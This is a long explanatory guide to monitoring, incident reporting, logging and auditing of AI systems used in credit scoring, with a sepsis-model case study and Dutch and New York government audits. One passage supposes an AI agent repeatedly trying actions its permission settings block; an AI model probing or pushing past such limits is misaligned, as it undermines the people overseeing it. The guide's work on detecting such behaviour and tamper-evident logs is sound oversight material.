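Errors in reading payslips are quicker to find, because a person can read the correct income from the payslip the same day. Checking all 3,000 payslips by hand each day would defeat the purpose of the software, so companies check a sample. Bizzi uses a second language model to score 1 percent of outputs. At the lender, that would be 30 payslips a day, and about four a week would contain a misreading if the error rate is 2 percent.

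A second model may make some of the same mistakes as the first. If it overlooks half of the misreadings, the lender will report an error rate of 1 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. People should reread part of the sample to measure how much the second model misses. At two minutes each, people could read all 30 in about an hour a day, so the lender could reasonably do without the second model.

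Paul and Nandy propose monitoring five signals in systems built on language models. Their software would convert each day's outputs into numerical representations of their meaning and measure how far they have moved from a baseline. It would also detect changes to the documents the system consults, to its instructions, and to any small add-on sets of trained parameters. Monthly tests would check for new capabilities, and any found would lead to a full new conformity assessment. However, none of the five signals measures how often the system is wrong. The outputs could shift because the applicants changed, and the language model could misread more payslips without much change in the overall pattern of incomes.

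An AI agent needs additional measures because it takes a series of actions. For the lender's agent that requests missing documents, staff could track the number of steps per application, the share of cases it hands to a person, and how often the permission settings block it. If the agent usually makes three blocked attempts a week and then makes 40 in a day, staff should find out why its behaviour has changed, even though the settings prevented any harm. Staff should also check whether applicants then upload the right document, because an agent can send 600 e-mails a day that ask for the wrong one.

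### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Some of the best evidence on how a deployed model can fall short comes from medicine. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scores inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

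*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the outcomes of 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, it flagged 18 percent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67 percent. Only 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

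Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. A different alert threshold could have reduced either the missed cases or the false alarms, but it could not have closed the gap between the AUC of 0.63 and Epic's figures, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The study covered a single hospital system. It also doesn't show drift, because the model may have been this weak in Michigan from the start.

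The Covid pandemic caused drift. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that the model's daily alerts rose by 43 percent around the arrival of the first Covid patients, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer inpatients. Fever and fast breathing had become common signs of Covid, a different disease from the one the model was meant to detect. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, according to Finlayson and colleagues in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The hospital could detect the problem from a count of alerts per patient, without waiting for a formal study of accuracy.

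A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), found a flaw in how people had measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model. It examined about 77,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time using scores from the whole stay, 62 percent using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent using only scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. Much of the apparent accuracy came from scores produced after staff already suspected an infection. Epic has since released a revised model that hospitals can train on their own patients, so these figures don't describe its current product.

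The lender could make the same mistake by testing its scores on records updated after it granted the loan. If those records include a missed first payment, the model will appear to predict defaults that had already begun. An examiner should check that each score in an accuracy report is the one the lender had on the day it decided on the loan.

### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, so data on accuracy alone is not enough. Where relevant, the analysis must include interaction with other AI systems, such as the effect of the language model's errors on the lender's scores. Under Article 9, the provider then uses the findings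 to update its risk assessment.

The provider must write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The Commission was due to prescribe the plan's contents in a binding act by February 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the July 2026 amendment replaced that act with guidance and a template, due by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the duties begin for credit scoring, so the lender would be unwise to wait for the template. A bank can build the required elements into the monitoring it already does under EU financial law, as long as the protection is equivalent.

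Article 26(5) gives the deployer a narrower duty to monitor the system using the provider's instructions and, where relevant, send information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. A financial institution meets the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules in EU financial law. That exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank should still expect to report incidents.

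Article 20 of the Act requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system immediately when it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements. An alert at the lender could therefore lead to a legal duty to act, and a record containing only the word "noted" would be hard to defend.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

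- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, the provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which can include the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three EU countries at once. A provider that doesn't yet know enough can send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

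The lender would normally send the report to its financial supervisor. Under the July amendment, some other companies report to the Commission's AI Office instead, chiefly those that build both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system based on it.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, lists the guidance among the Commission's plans for 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes account of the July amendment and still describes the Commission's guidance as a draft. The bank gives 2 December 2027 as the start date of the reporting duty for uses such as credit scoring.

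Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The lender is both provider and deployer of its loan system, so it has those duties from the start.

The draft would also narrow what financial firms report under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because they already report major technology incidents under DORA. The European Commission gives the example of a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

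It is less clear how many people a breach must affect. The draft guidance would limit reports to breaches that interfere significantly with fundamental rights "on a large scale". The Act's definition contains no such limit, and a court might not accept one that appears only in guidance. The language model that misreads 6 percent of one ethnic group's payslips and 1.3 percent of everyone else's is a hard case. Discrimination law might permit a justified difference in error rates, but it is difficult to think of a good justification for misreading one group's payslips more often. A cautious lender would send an incomplete report and continue to investigate.

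Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authority before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, overwritten training data and changes to log files. Instead of repairing the language model at once, the lender could pause the payslip reader, have staff type in the incomes, keep a copy of the settings and logs, and inform its supervisor before changing anything.

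Reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors badly may never face a deadline. An examiner who finds no incident reports should ask whether the monitoring could have detected an incident.

### Outcomes analysis in American banks

The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 uses the term "outcomes analysis" for comparing a model's outputs with what happened. It can include back-testing, in which a bank compares past predictions with later results, and a closer look at unusually large errors. If errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, the guidance suggests adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. Recalibration might mean raising every applicant's estimated probability of default by a fifth, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

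In the guidance, ongoing monitoring also covers changes in a bank's products, clients, activities and markets, so the bank can act before any outcomes arrive. If the lender starts offering loans of 40,000 euros instead of 20,000, it already knows that its past results are a weaker guide. How often a bank monitors a model should depend on the model's importance and on how quickly new data become available. When a bank urgently needs a model and uses it before finishing validation, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

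The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to bring about changes. At the lender, an analyst whose bonus depends on the number of loans would be a poor choice to judge whether a rise in late payments is serious.

SR 26-2 does not cover the payslip reader. For this system, the OCC's examiner framework places performance monitoring under "oversight", which concerns who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. An examiner is therefore likely to ask for the names of those people as well as performance charts.

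### How an auditor tests the monitoring

Suppose the lender has set its alert level for the stability index at 0.05. The auditor starts with the raw data, October's stored scores, and calculates an index of 0.064, but the lender's report shows 0.041. The figures differ because someone merged the two lower bands into one and the two upper bands into another. With two bands, the expected shares are 50 and 50 percent and the actual shares are 60 and 40 percent, which gives 0.041. The change log dates the merger to 20 October, six days after the first breach.

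A lender can have good reasons to change a threshold or the way it calculates a measure. The auditor looks for a written reason, approval by someone other than the person responsible for the breach, and a test of the change's effect. To see that effect, the auditor recalculates the past year's figures under the new rule. If the new rule would have missed seven of the nine alerts that led to repairs, it is too lax.

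The baseline needs the same check. If the lender compares each month with the month before, it can miss a slow change. Suppose the lowest band grows from 20 to 30 percent over ten months, and the other bands change just as steadily. Each monthly index would be below 0.001, although the index over the full ten months would be the same 0.064.

The auditor also compares the number of applications in the monitoring report with the number the lender received. A report that covers 81,000 of September's 90,000 applications might be missing three days of applications, or every application whose payslip the language model failed to read. The second gap would be much worse, because it would leave out the cases that monitoring should catch.

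Next, the auditor traces past alerts to the decisions that followed. There are usually few enough to read them all, and for each one the auditor asks who received it, how long they took to open it, what they found and what they changed. If staff closed 12 of 18 alerts within a minute and gave no reason, they were probably ignoring them. The cause may be too many false alarms. A lender that tracks 40 measures every day, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, will get about two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. Reducing that chance to 0.1 percent would leave about 15 a year, but the lender would take longer to detect small changes.

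Past alerts show only the problems that the monitoring caught. To test what it misses, the auditor takes a week of past applications and divides one income in ten by twelve, as if the software had mistaken monthly pay for yearly pay and converted it to a monthly figure, then replays the applications in a copy of the system. The auditor then records whether an alert goes off, how many days it takes, and whether it reaches someone with the authority to stop the system.

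## Documentation, logs and the reconstruction of a decision

An auditor can replay a week of past applications only if the lender has kept them, along with the models and settings it used that week. The lender needs records that describe the system and how it has changed (technical documentation, the model inventory and change records). It also needs logs, which are automatic, time-stamped records of events, such as the income figure that the language model returned for one payslip. The documentation may state that a reviewer confirms every refusal, but the lender needs a log to show that someone confirmed a particular one.

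### The documents that describe the system

Article 11 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, as far as they apply to the system.

| Part of Annex IV | Example at the lender | An examiner's check |
|---|---|---|
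| General description: purpose, versions, connected software, hardware, user interface, instructions | Version 7 of the scoring model, the payslip reader and the review screen | Compare the version numbers with the live system |
| Development: outside models and tools, design choices, architecture, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, security | A diagram of how the income figure reaches the scoring model; signed and dated test reports | Trace one reported result to the raw test data |
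| Capabilities, limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable risks and choice of metrics | Error rates by payslip language | Recalculate one of the rates |
| Risk management and relevant changes over the system's life | Each change to the cut-off score, with the reason | Compare the list with the software's own change history |
| Standards applied and declaration of conformity | A signed declaration that names the system | Check that it covers the system in use |
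| Monitoring after release | The monitoring plan | Ask for the latest results |

The quickest way to find out-of-date documentation is to compare it with the software's change history. If the history contains 14 changes to models and settings since January and the documentation describes 11, the examiner reads the other three. These might include a corrected spelling mistake, or the exemption that let the marketing team's account request scores.

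The model inventory should index these documents. An examiner who has the date of a refusal should be able to look up which version of each model was live that day, then open the documentation for that version.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form to provide the Annex IV information. The Commission must create the form, and notified bodies must accept it. In July 2026 the EU extended this option to small mid-caps, which are too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses under the EU's definition but have fewer than 750 employees. The form simplifies only the technical documentation, so a small lender still has the same logging duties as a large one.

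### What Article 12 requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring.

The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. Those systems must be able to log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For credit scoring, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

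Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, give a longer list of fields: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. They also count it as a gap if staff log events by hand or only for a sample of cases, or if an entry doesn't identify the system version. They call their fields mandatory, which goes further than the wording of Article 12, but a loan decision would be difficult to reconstruct without them.

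### One refused loan

In September, an applicant complains about a refusal dated 12 May. The examiner uses her application number to find the photographed payslip, which shows a monthly income of 2,450 euros. The language model had returned 2,150. The scoring model used that figure and her other details to estimate a 10.4 percent chance of default. The cut-off was 10 percent, so the software proposed a refusal. The review screen gave the main reason as "income low for the amount requested". A reviewer confirmed the refusal after 35 seconds without opening the payslip, and the letter went out 20 minutes later.

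The examiner then enters 2,450 into the archived scoring model and leaves everything else unchanged. The estimate falls to 9.6 percent, below the cut-off. Without the misreading, the software would have proposed approving the loan and no reviewer would have seen the case.

Each step of this reconstruction depends on particular fields in the log.

| Step | Fields to record | What nobody can establish without them |
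|---|---|---|
| Application | Application number, time, reference to the stored payslip | Whether the applicant sent this payslip or a different one |
| Income | Figure returned; versions of the language model and its instructions; settings | Whether an update caused the misreading, and who else it affected |
| Credit data | The values received and their date | Whether the bureau corrected its data after the refusal |
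| Score | Every input, the version of the scoring model and its surrounding code, the result | Whether the model produced this score |
| Proposal | The cut-off in force and the outcome | Whether the refusal followed from the score |
| Explanation | The exact text on the reviewer's screen | What the reviewer knew |
| Review | Reviewer's identity, records opened, times, decision, reason | Whether a person considered the case |
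| Letter | Text, time and delivery | Whether the applicant received the real reason |

The lender should store the explanation rather than regenerate it later, because newer software might give a different reason for the same score. It also needs the application number in every log entry. If the payslip reader's log contains only the supplier's request number, the lender may have every entry but be unable to tell which belong to this applicant. The computers' clocks must also agree. If one runs half an hour slow, the letter could appear to have been sent before the reviewer confirmed the refusal.

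The checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers several of the same points for hiring software. It includes a record of each call to an outside AI component, with the component's version and what it returned, and an index that lets investigators search the logs.

Applicants can already ask for explanations that depend on such records. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, while the July amendment postponed the logging duty in Article 12 to 2 December 2027. For 16 months, a company may owe someone an explanation but have no duty under Article 12 to keep the log that the explanation depends on.

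### How long to keep the records

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies for 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service. Read literally, that period can end while the system is still in use. A lender that put a system into service in January 2028 and used it until 2040 could discard the documents in January 2038. It would be wiser to keep them for some years after the last decision made with the system.

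Logs have a much shorter minimum retention period. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep the technical documentation and the logs as part of the records that EU financial law requires. An authority can demand access to the provider's logs with a reasoned request.

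Keeping logs for six months would not be long enough for the lender. If the applicant refused on 12 May had complained in December, the lender could already have deleted the log. The lender also needs old scores to compare with defaults up to two years later. In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications and related records for 25 months after notifying the applicant of a decision.

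The words "under their control" exclude logs that only the supplier holds. The lender may have no access to the language model company's logs, so it should save the request, the answer and the version identifier itself. A company that uses a finished product on the vendor's computers might control no logs at all, so it should secure access to them in the contract. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs.

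Driouich and colleagues built software that compares a company's stated retention period with the six-month minimum. It caught every such gap in their test, which covered 41 questionnaire answers about nine AI systems. The software checks only what a company reports, so an examiner should also ask to see the oldest log entry the company still has.

### How an auditor tests traceability

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how an output or decision came about. The auditor tests it by picking 59 decisions at random, as for other controls, and asking for the full record of each.

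The auditor should pick the cases from the letters sent and loans paid out, because a sample drawn from the log can't include a decision that the software failed to log. A second sample, drawn from the log, would reveal any entries that match no real application. A deadline of perhaps two working days for producing the files also helps, because a lender whose staff need three weeks to assemble one file will struggle to answer complaints on time. The auditor checks when each document was created, in case someone wrote the reviewer's reason after the auditor asked for the file.

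Next, the auditor reruns the decisions on the archived version of the scoring model. The archive has to include the model file, the settings, the versions of supporting software and the code that prepares the inputs. The same model will give a different score if newer code fills in a missing address history differently.

Suppose 56 of the 59 scores match. The auditor took the inputs from the lender's current database, so the next step is to rerun the other three with the inputs in the log. If that reproduces the original scores, the model version is right and the database has changed since the decision, perhaps because the bureau corrected someone's payment history. If a score still doesn't match, the lender may have archived the wrong version, or someone may have changed the score or the log.

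### When a language model gives a different answer

Given the same input, the scoring model should return the same number every time. The payslip reader might not return the same output, because it is a language model, which produces text in small pieces called tokens and usually picks each one partly at random from a list of likely candidates. Engineers can remove this deliberate randomness by always choosing the most likely token, or make it repeatable by fixing the "seed" that the software uses to generate random numbers.

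Even then, the answer can vary. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the last digits. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3, for example, gives a slightly different total from adding 0.2 and 0.3 first. A supplier processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such as a 1 and a 4 on a blurred payslip, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Mahale identifies this dependence on batches, rather than control of the seed, as the limit on exact replay. The supplier may also have retired the old version.

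The auditor can still read the stored payslip and compare it with the stored answer. The auditor can also give the scoring model the logged figure of 2,150 and confirm that it produces the logged 10.4 percent. If the old version of the model that read the payslip is available, the auditor can run the same payslip through it 20 times. If six runs return 2,150, the model misreads this payslip often enough to explain the original error. If all 20 return 2,450, the model could still misread it up to about 14 percent of the time, but the auditor should check whether the log records the right version and whether anyone has altered the entry.

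The cause of a decision by an AI agent is harder to find, because changing one step may change every step after it. Mahale uses an artificial chain of four steps to show the problem. The first and third steps have no effect on the outcome. The second retrieves 0 or 1 at random. The fourth copies that value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the second and fourth values.

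One way to measure a step's influence is to rerun it and let all later steps make new random choices. On this chain, that method gives the useless first step exactly the same effect as the decisive second step, the retrieval, because rerunning the first step also leads to a new retrieval. Reusing the original random choices in the later steps correctly gives the useless steps no effect. But in about one run in ten, when the fourth step reverses the value, this second method also gives the retrieval no effect, because the average of a value and its reverse is always one half.

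Mahale concludes that the record should include the original random choices so a reader can tell why an effect came out as zero. He has published a plan for testing the methods on a real system but hasn't yet run the test. An outside supplier may not disclose those random choices, so the lender could probably save only each step's inputs and outputs.

### Detecting altered logs

After the complaint in September, a manager might be tempted to change the reviewer's time in the log from 35 seconds to four minutes. The lender can make such a change detectable with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short code called a fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

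The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the fingerprint of entry *n*. Changing an entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, and deleting an entry breaks the chain at that point.

Someone with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain after making the change. To guard against this, the lender sends the latest fingerprint every night to an outsider, perhaps its auditor. If someone alters an entry from 12 May in September, the recalculated fingerprint won't match the one the auditor received that night in May. The outsider doesn't need to see the applicants' data.

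With a simple chain, an auditor who checks one entry against that night's fingerprint has to recalculate the fingerprints of all the entries after it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe logs that instead use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. If the lender writes 24,000 entries a day, an auditor can check any of them with about 15 other fingerprints.

Comparing file sizes is a poor way to detect changes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite one set of measurements in which 298 web pages changed between two observations, but 294 of them stayed exactly the same length.

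A chain protects only what the software wrote, so if the software recorded a false figure of four minutes, the chain would preserve it. Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs, so an examiner can't report a breach of that article just because a lender has no chain. The examiner can still ask who can edit the log and whether a copy exists on a system those people can't reach.

### What ordinary logs leave out

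Several papers from 2026 argue that a log of inputs, outputs, versions and errors is not enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* focuses on how people and the system work together. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who was in charge or from uncorrected misunderstandings, and that ordinary logs omit both. The paper proposes recording when authority passes between a person and the system, what the system was supposed to do and what it did, when someone exercised oversight, how people corrected errors, what the parties relied on, and who made the final decision.

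Suppose a reviewer at the lender phones an applicant, learns that he has a new job and wants to approve the loan, but her manager tells her to confirm the refusal. An ordinary log would show only her confirmation, while the proposed fields would let an examiner see that the manager had made the decision.

The paper calls ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together. This reading of Article 12 is contestable, because the article requires logging of events relevant to its three purposes and doesn't mention conversations or changes of authority. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act separates logging from human oversight and specifies no session log for agents. So far, the only support for the proposal is an invented hiring process and one real dispute, in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong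 advice about bereavement fares. Still, a lender that relies on human reviewers to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions has good reason to record what they did.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that even a complete, unaltered log may not be enough to settle a legal question. To establish a fact such as "protected data left the company", a record must identify the legal category of the event and the relation that makes the statement true. An entry showing only that an agent sent a message doesn't show whether the message contained protected data or went to someone outside the company.

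In Janssen's main example, one agent is allowed to read confidential files about a business deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk, but the company breaks the rules if information from the files reaches the traders. To establish whether that happened, the record would have to trace the content of the message back to its source, because a list of the two actions isn't enough.

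He applies the same reasoning to human intervention. The lender's log shows that a reviewer confirmed the refusal after 35 seconds, but she could have stopped it only if she had the authority to override it and enough time before the letter left. An examiner would need to know what permissions she had on 12 May and when the letter entered the mailing queue.

Part of this argument is true by definition, since nobody can answer a question from a record that lacks the necessary information. Janssen acknowledges that his criterion may be trivial if companies' records already include these details. He plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different amounts of detail, and accepts that he would be wrong if the panel with a bare log did as well as the panel with the fullest record. He reports no results yet. His criterion also excludes fairness, which concerns patterns across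 many decisions. The criterion is most useful when a company is choosing its log fields, because staff can list the questions a regulator may ask and check whether they could answer them from the planned fields.

With agents, the evidence may also be spread across several systems. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that the complete decision may not be in any one log, and leaves the formal design of a shared record to future work.

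### Cost, privacy and data minimisation

More logging isn't always better. If each photographed payslip takes up 2 megabytes, the lender's 3,000 a day come to about 2.2 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. The larger drawbacks are the engineers' time, any delay that logging adds for applicants, and the harm if someone steals the records.

A payslip can contain a home address, a tax number and, in Germany, a church-tax entry that reveals the person's religion. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and must not keep it longer than necessary. The lender could store the photograph in a restricted archive, put only a reference to it in the log, and give each its own deletion date. Keeping full records for only a random sample of applications would protect privacy better, but most applicants who complained would have no complete record of their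 own case.

Companies also need to consider the privacy of their staff, because a log of every document a reviewer opens, with times to the second, is close surveillance. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system recorded use by each customer organisation but not by each overseer. Identifying individuals would have required changes to the login and logging software and might have conflicted with privacy. The Act's explicit requirement to identify the people who verify results applies only to remote biometric identification. The lender could still justify recording its reviewers' identities, since it can't otherwise find one who confirms every refusal without reading it. But it could limit who sees the identities and use codes in routine reports.

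*Traccia* (2026) presents a logging platform that stores fingerprints of each input and output and links the decision to the person who approved it. An auditor can use a fingerprint to check that a payslip is unchanged but can't recover the payslip from it, so the deployer still needs to keep the data.

Tamper protection can also conflict with deletion, because removing an applicant's data from a chained log breaks the chain. The lender can avoid this by storing the data elsewhere and keeping only the data's fingerprints in the chain. If a fingerprint were calculated from an income figure alone, someone could easily recover the figure by trying every plausible income. The software should therefore add a long random number before calculating the fingerprint, store that number with the data, and delete the two together.

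### The unfinished logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on logging for AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 should eventually help companies choose which fields to log. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and is meant to create a presumption of compliance.

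According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard covered logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The information to be logged included error details, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft offered a sample data structure but didn't require a fixed one. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, storage, retention, log protection and privacy.

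The international standard reached its final draft by June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, which suggests that it has been published or soon will be, but the page still describes the European version as a final draft. The European logging standard is further behind. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page.

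CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if they are approved at the comment stage. The standards bodies then leave the comments for the next edition, so a company might have to adapt to a revised text soon after the first is published.

A published standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the Official Journal cites it. The standards bodies had published EN 18286, on quality management, by 30 July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the Official Journal cited it about eleven weeks later. If the logging standard is published on schedule and its citation takes as long, the citation would come in mid-August 2027, less than four months before the lender's duties begin. The lender should choose its log fields well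 before then, because it may be unable to recover a missing version number for a loan it has already refused.

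## What completed examinations have found and what they miss

Few companies publish examinations of their AI systems, so most of the detailed public evidence comes from government auditors, who report to parliaments and the public.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers algorithms at nine public bodies. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The Court chose algorithms that greatly affect people or businesses and that it thought likely to have problems, so this result can't be used as a pass rate for the Dutch government as a whole.

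The Court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), explains the method. The auditors used a framework that covers governance, model and data, privacy, and IT controls, with ethical questions included in all four. They asked each body to explain and document how it limited each risk. At least two auditors then rated every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the body could respond before the rating became final. The auditors then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high, taking other safeguards into account. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one main element.

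| What the algorithm does | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners' addresses | Met | |
| Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Met | |
| Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Met | |
| Assesses applications for housing benefit | Not met | IT controls |
| Assesses applications for state pensions | Not met | IT controls |
| Assesses applications for Covid business support | Not met | IT controls |
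| Checks the quality of passport photographs | Not met | No clear agreements with the supplier; no data-protection assessment; IT controls |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Not met | No recorded agreements with the supplier; IT controls |
| Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Not met | No bias checks; no data-protection assessment; IT controls |

The most common weakness was in access control, which has little to do with AI. None of the six bodies that failed could show that access to the algorithm and its data was limited to staff who needed it. Both technically complex algorithms failed, but so did four of the seven simple ones.

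The passport agency had outsourced its algorithm under a contract with little detail on how the software should work. The agency did not know which features of a photograph the software used and could not check whether it still worked properly. If the software rejected more photographs of people from one ethnic group, the agency might not notice.

Seven of the nine bodies had carried out a data-protection impact assessment, but most did not check for bias. This is probably because data-protection law requires a specific document, while the duty not to discriminate does not require a particular test. Staff often took the absence of error messages as proof that the software had processed every case. The Court recommends comparing inputs with outputs, which would reveal any missing applications.

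The auditors relied on documents, interviews and what staff showed them. A pass therefore shows that a body had taken measures against the listed risks, but not how often its system made errors. The agency responsible for the Covid support scheme had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody could say whether it had refused the right applications.

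After the audit, the minister for digital affairs asked the ministries' own information and privacy officers whether the government could responsibly keep using the six algorithms. They answered that existing measures controlled the risks well enough for now. Some audited bodies rejected part of the findings, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

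Switching an algorithm off has drawbacks too. In 2020 the Dutch benefits office stopped using a model that picked out applications for manual checks, and the data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality had been discriminatory. Without any model, the office needed more staff to find the same number of mistakes.

### Later audits of governments

The Court now examines three algorithms in each annual audit, according to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), a junior interior minister. In a survey reported by DutchNews.nl (2024), the Court counted 82 AI systems in use for regulation and compliance alone, which would take about 27 years to audit at that rate.

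One of the 2026 audits examined iTrechter, police software that searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns of suspicious behaviour. Officers on a motorway team decide which of its alerts to follow up. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reports that the police wholly or partly controlled most of the 48 risks the auditors tested. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year.

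But the police had not carried out the data-protection assessment that the law requires, which was also missing for their crime forecasts in 2022. They had also been planning to replace the ageing software for five years. They did not track what happened after a hit on the motorway team's profiles, so they could not say how many hits officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. Rite Aid's records had the same gap. Without such records, a deployment can do well on a list of risks even though nobody knows whether it works.

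The Court also asked for improvements to an algorithm that Dutch customs uses in export controls. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) rates the government's export-control policy as only moderate, partly because the algorithm needs improvement.

Auditors elsewhere have mostly looked at how governments manage AI in general. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements only partly effective. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined AI at four state agencies, including the prison service and the motor vehicle department. He found no inventory of AI systems and little training, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024, according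 to Government Technology.

In August 2026 the Comptroller published an audit of New York City's AI governance. One of his concerns was that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson told City & State New York (2026) that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That number doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

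Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

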